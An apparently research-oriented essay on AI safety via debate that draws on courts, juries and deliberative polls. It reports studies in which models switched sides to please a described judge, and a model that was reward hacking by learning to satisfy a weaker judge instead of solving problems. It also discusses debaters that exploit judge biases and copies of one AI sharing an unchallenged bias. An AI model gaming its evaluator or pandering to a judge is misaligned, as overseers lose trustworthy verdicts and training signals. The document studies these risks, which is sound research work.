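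The proposed remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average of several estimates. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a constant bias doesn't. Suppose a challenge to one estimate succeeds only if the estimate is off by at least 5 percentage points. In the model, the limit for an average falls with the square root of the number of estimates, so for 25 estimates it would be 1 point. A debater that shifts every estimate by 2 points in the same direction would pass each individual check but fail the combined one. This remedy requires more work from the judge, and it depends on the opponent challenging the bias, which it might not do if both debaters are copies of the same AI and share that bias.

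The model has no human judges, so we can't use it to estimate how strongly people would respond to such selection. But the debater has more freedom on a value question than in the bridge case, because no correct verdict limits what it can argue for. For example, it might change the verdict by choosing whether to describe the same injuries as a yearly total or as a risk to each resident.

This weakens the case for relying on vetted facts to keep a debate fair. A briefing committee can check each statement and still miss the effect of the whole selection. An opponent helps by restating the same fact in the other form, but the judge then has to decide which form gives the better picture.

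### Advocates without clients

A lawyer who misleads a judge may have to appear before the same judge next month. AI debaters don't have careers to protect, although a developer could keep a public record of how often each model made false statements. Showing the judge this record would conflict with another safeguard, hiding the models' identities. The developer could instead keep the record from the judge but use it when choosing debaters.

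Clients also give advocates a reason to search for evidence. In the fact-buying experiment, students whose pay depended on the verdict searched harder when the evidence was against them. An AI debater trained to win has a similar incentive, so this finding should carry over to AI debate fairly well. The findings on acceptance carry over less well, because defendants valued having an attorney they had chosen, and the people affected by a speed limit don't choose the AI debaters that argue about it.

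A debater that has no client and can pick its own side may pick the one the judge seems likely to favour. Carro and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiment on 145 subjective questions. They described to a model a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own stance, then asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, if a model put duty ahead of retribution, they would tell it that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

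If both debaters argued for what the judge already believed, the judge would hear no opposing case. Carro and colleagues prevented this by giving the opponent the remaining side. Courts and debating leagues avoid the problem in much the same way, so the experiment is a point in favour of assigning sides, although the original proposal favoured letting debaters choose.

Switching sides made the models less persuasive when they argued against their own stance. Yet when another AI compared pairs of arguments from the same model, it rated those against the model's stance as clearer and more relevant. A judge who scores the quality of individual arguments might therefore choose a different winner from one who judges the debate as a whole. The same split appears on Lincoln-Douglas ballots when the debater with fewer points wins.

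The judge in these debates was also an AI, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to remain objective. It never saw the description that the debaters had read. The experiment therefore shows that models try to please a judge, but not that doing so helps them win. On a given question, the judge chose the same answer in about 85 per cent of the debates, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues suspect that its existing views decided many of the debates. One answer may instead have had the better case, but this consistency is not evidence that the debates improved the judge's decisions.

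People may not share an AI judge's weaknesses. This AI judge favoured the second speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the 369 people who judged AI debates did better when the correct side spoke first, though presentation alone moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

### Discussion, reasons and appeals

Jurors talk before they decide, and Carro and colleagues tested whether doing the same would help the judges of an AI debate. In one of their 2026 experiments, small groups read a debate, answered privately and then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Individual accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after.

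The researchers also calculated what groups would have decided by voting after the debate without talking. A simple majority vote was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3 per cent. They report that voting gained nearly 20 percentage points from before the debate to after it, more than discussion did. Much of the difference in gains comes from the starting points, because before the debate the groups' majorities were right only 43 to 46 per cent of the time, while 52 per cent of the individuals in the discussion experiment were right. Voting and discussion ended with similar accuracy, so the safer conclusion is that a short discussion added nothing, not that voting is much better.

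Pressure to agree harmed some AI panels. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. A lone copy with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone copy with the wrong answer. Panels of seven different models, which did not have to agree, improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent by deliberating. These models also had different invented backgrounds, so the variety of models or of backgrounds could have helped.

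These results strengthen the advice from the punitive damages studies to collect private judgments before anyone talks. They apply less to deliberative polls, where people spend a weekend with a moderator and can question experts. They also concern factual questions, on which a confident person is more likely to know something useful. In the human experiment, judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. But someone who is very confident about how to weigh injuries against delays may just care more about one of them, so a town would have less reason to give that person's vote extra weight.

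Professional judges usually have to explain their decisions, and a higher court can overturn them. Jurors normally give no reasons, so on this point the jury studies are closer to AI debate than the evidence about professional judges is. The judge of an AI debate could write a short explanation naming the deciding argument. A second judge could then check that a debater had made that argument and that the other side hadn't answered it. This would catch careless verdicts, and a judge who expects the check may read more carefully.

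An appeal could work in a similar way. A better-informed panel would rehear a random selection of debates, along with any that people affected by the verdict wanted to contest. The panel could correct a mistaken forecast of injuries. But if the first judge had understood everything and cared more about bus passengers, there would be no error to correct. The panel could only replace the judge's values with its own, and the town would need a reason to prefer the panel's values.

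### Minutes instead of weekends

The judging sessions on COVID-19 claims lasted about 11 minutes on average. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most 600 words. A Lincoln-Douglas round lasts about 40 minutes, and participants in America in One Room spent a long weekend on five issues. The large changes of opinion at deliberative polls are therefore weak evidence about how a quick AI debate would affect opinions. The half-hour video in Tanzania is closer in length to an AI debate, and its viewers learned facts without detectably changing their views on policy.

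Short exchanges can change opinions, but most of the effect may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues ran conversations that took about 14 minutes. Among people they reached again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is a poor result if the aim is lasting views, although people might have formed more stable opinions if they had also heard an opponent's arguments. Nobody seems to have followed up the judges of AI debates for long enough to find out.

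Giving judges more time would help them follow a difficult argument, but the debaters could use the same time to produce many more claims than anyone could check. Lengthening the judge's reading time without lengthening the speeches would be better. Strict word limits, however, could favor slogans over sound moral arguments, which may need several careful distinctions.

### When verdicts train the debaters

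A court's verdict settles one case, and lawyers have few cases to learn from. Suppose one style of argument wins 52 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to the merits. A lawyer who uses it in 50 trials can expect 26 wins instead of 25 and will never notice the difference. Over 100,000 AI training debates, it wins about 52,000 times instead of 50,000, which is far too many to be luck, and training will make the style more common.

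The biases that researchers found in human judging therefore matter more for AI debate than their size suggests. A judge who slightly favours fluent speakers does limited damage at a debating tournament, but the same preference applied throughout training could shape every debater. Evidence that human procedures work well may also overstate how well they would hold up in AI debate, because it comes from advocates who had not practised against the same kind of judge thousands of times.

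Training for persuasion can go wrong when only one side speaks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study with 76,977 participants, found that the training and prompting methods that made AI systems more persuasive also made them less accurate. An opponent seems to help, since *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as debaters were trained to win, but not as lone consultants were.

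In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. In the one-sided version, the judge saw only the solution. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct solutions eventually fell because the model was learning to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problems. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the one-sided version. Training on the real answers gave 77.3 per cent.

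This is good evidence that an opponent can protect a training signal, although the advantage at the peak was small and the debate setup needed careful design. In early trials that didn't limit the length of the critic's replies, the critic won almost every debate, including many in which the solution must have been right. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

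They could see this happening because mathematics problems have answers. If debaters trained on speed limits and assisted dying, the researchers would see only the judge's scores, and rising scores could mean better arguments or better ways of pleasing the judge. A partial solution is to set aside a panel of judges who have plenty of time and whose verdicts are never used in training. If the ordinary judges and this panel increasingly disagreed about the same debates, the debaters would probably be learning the ordinary judges' weaknesses. Researchers could also vary the speaking order and the wording of the question throughout training. If these changes altered more verdicts at the end than at the beginning, researchers would know that training had made the judging worse, even without knowing the right speed limit.
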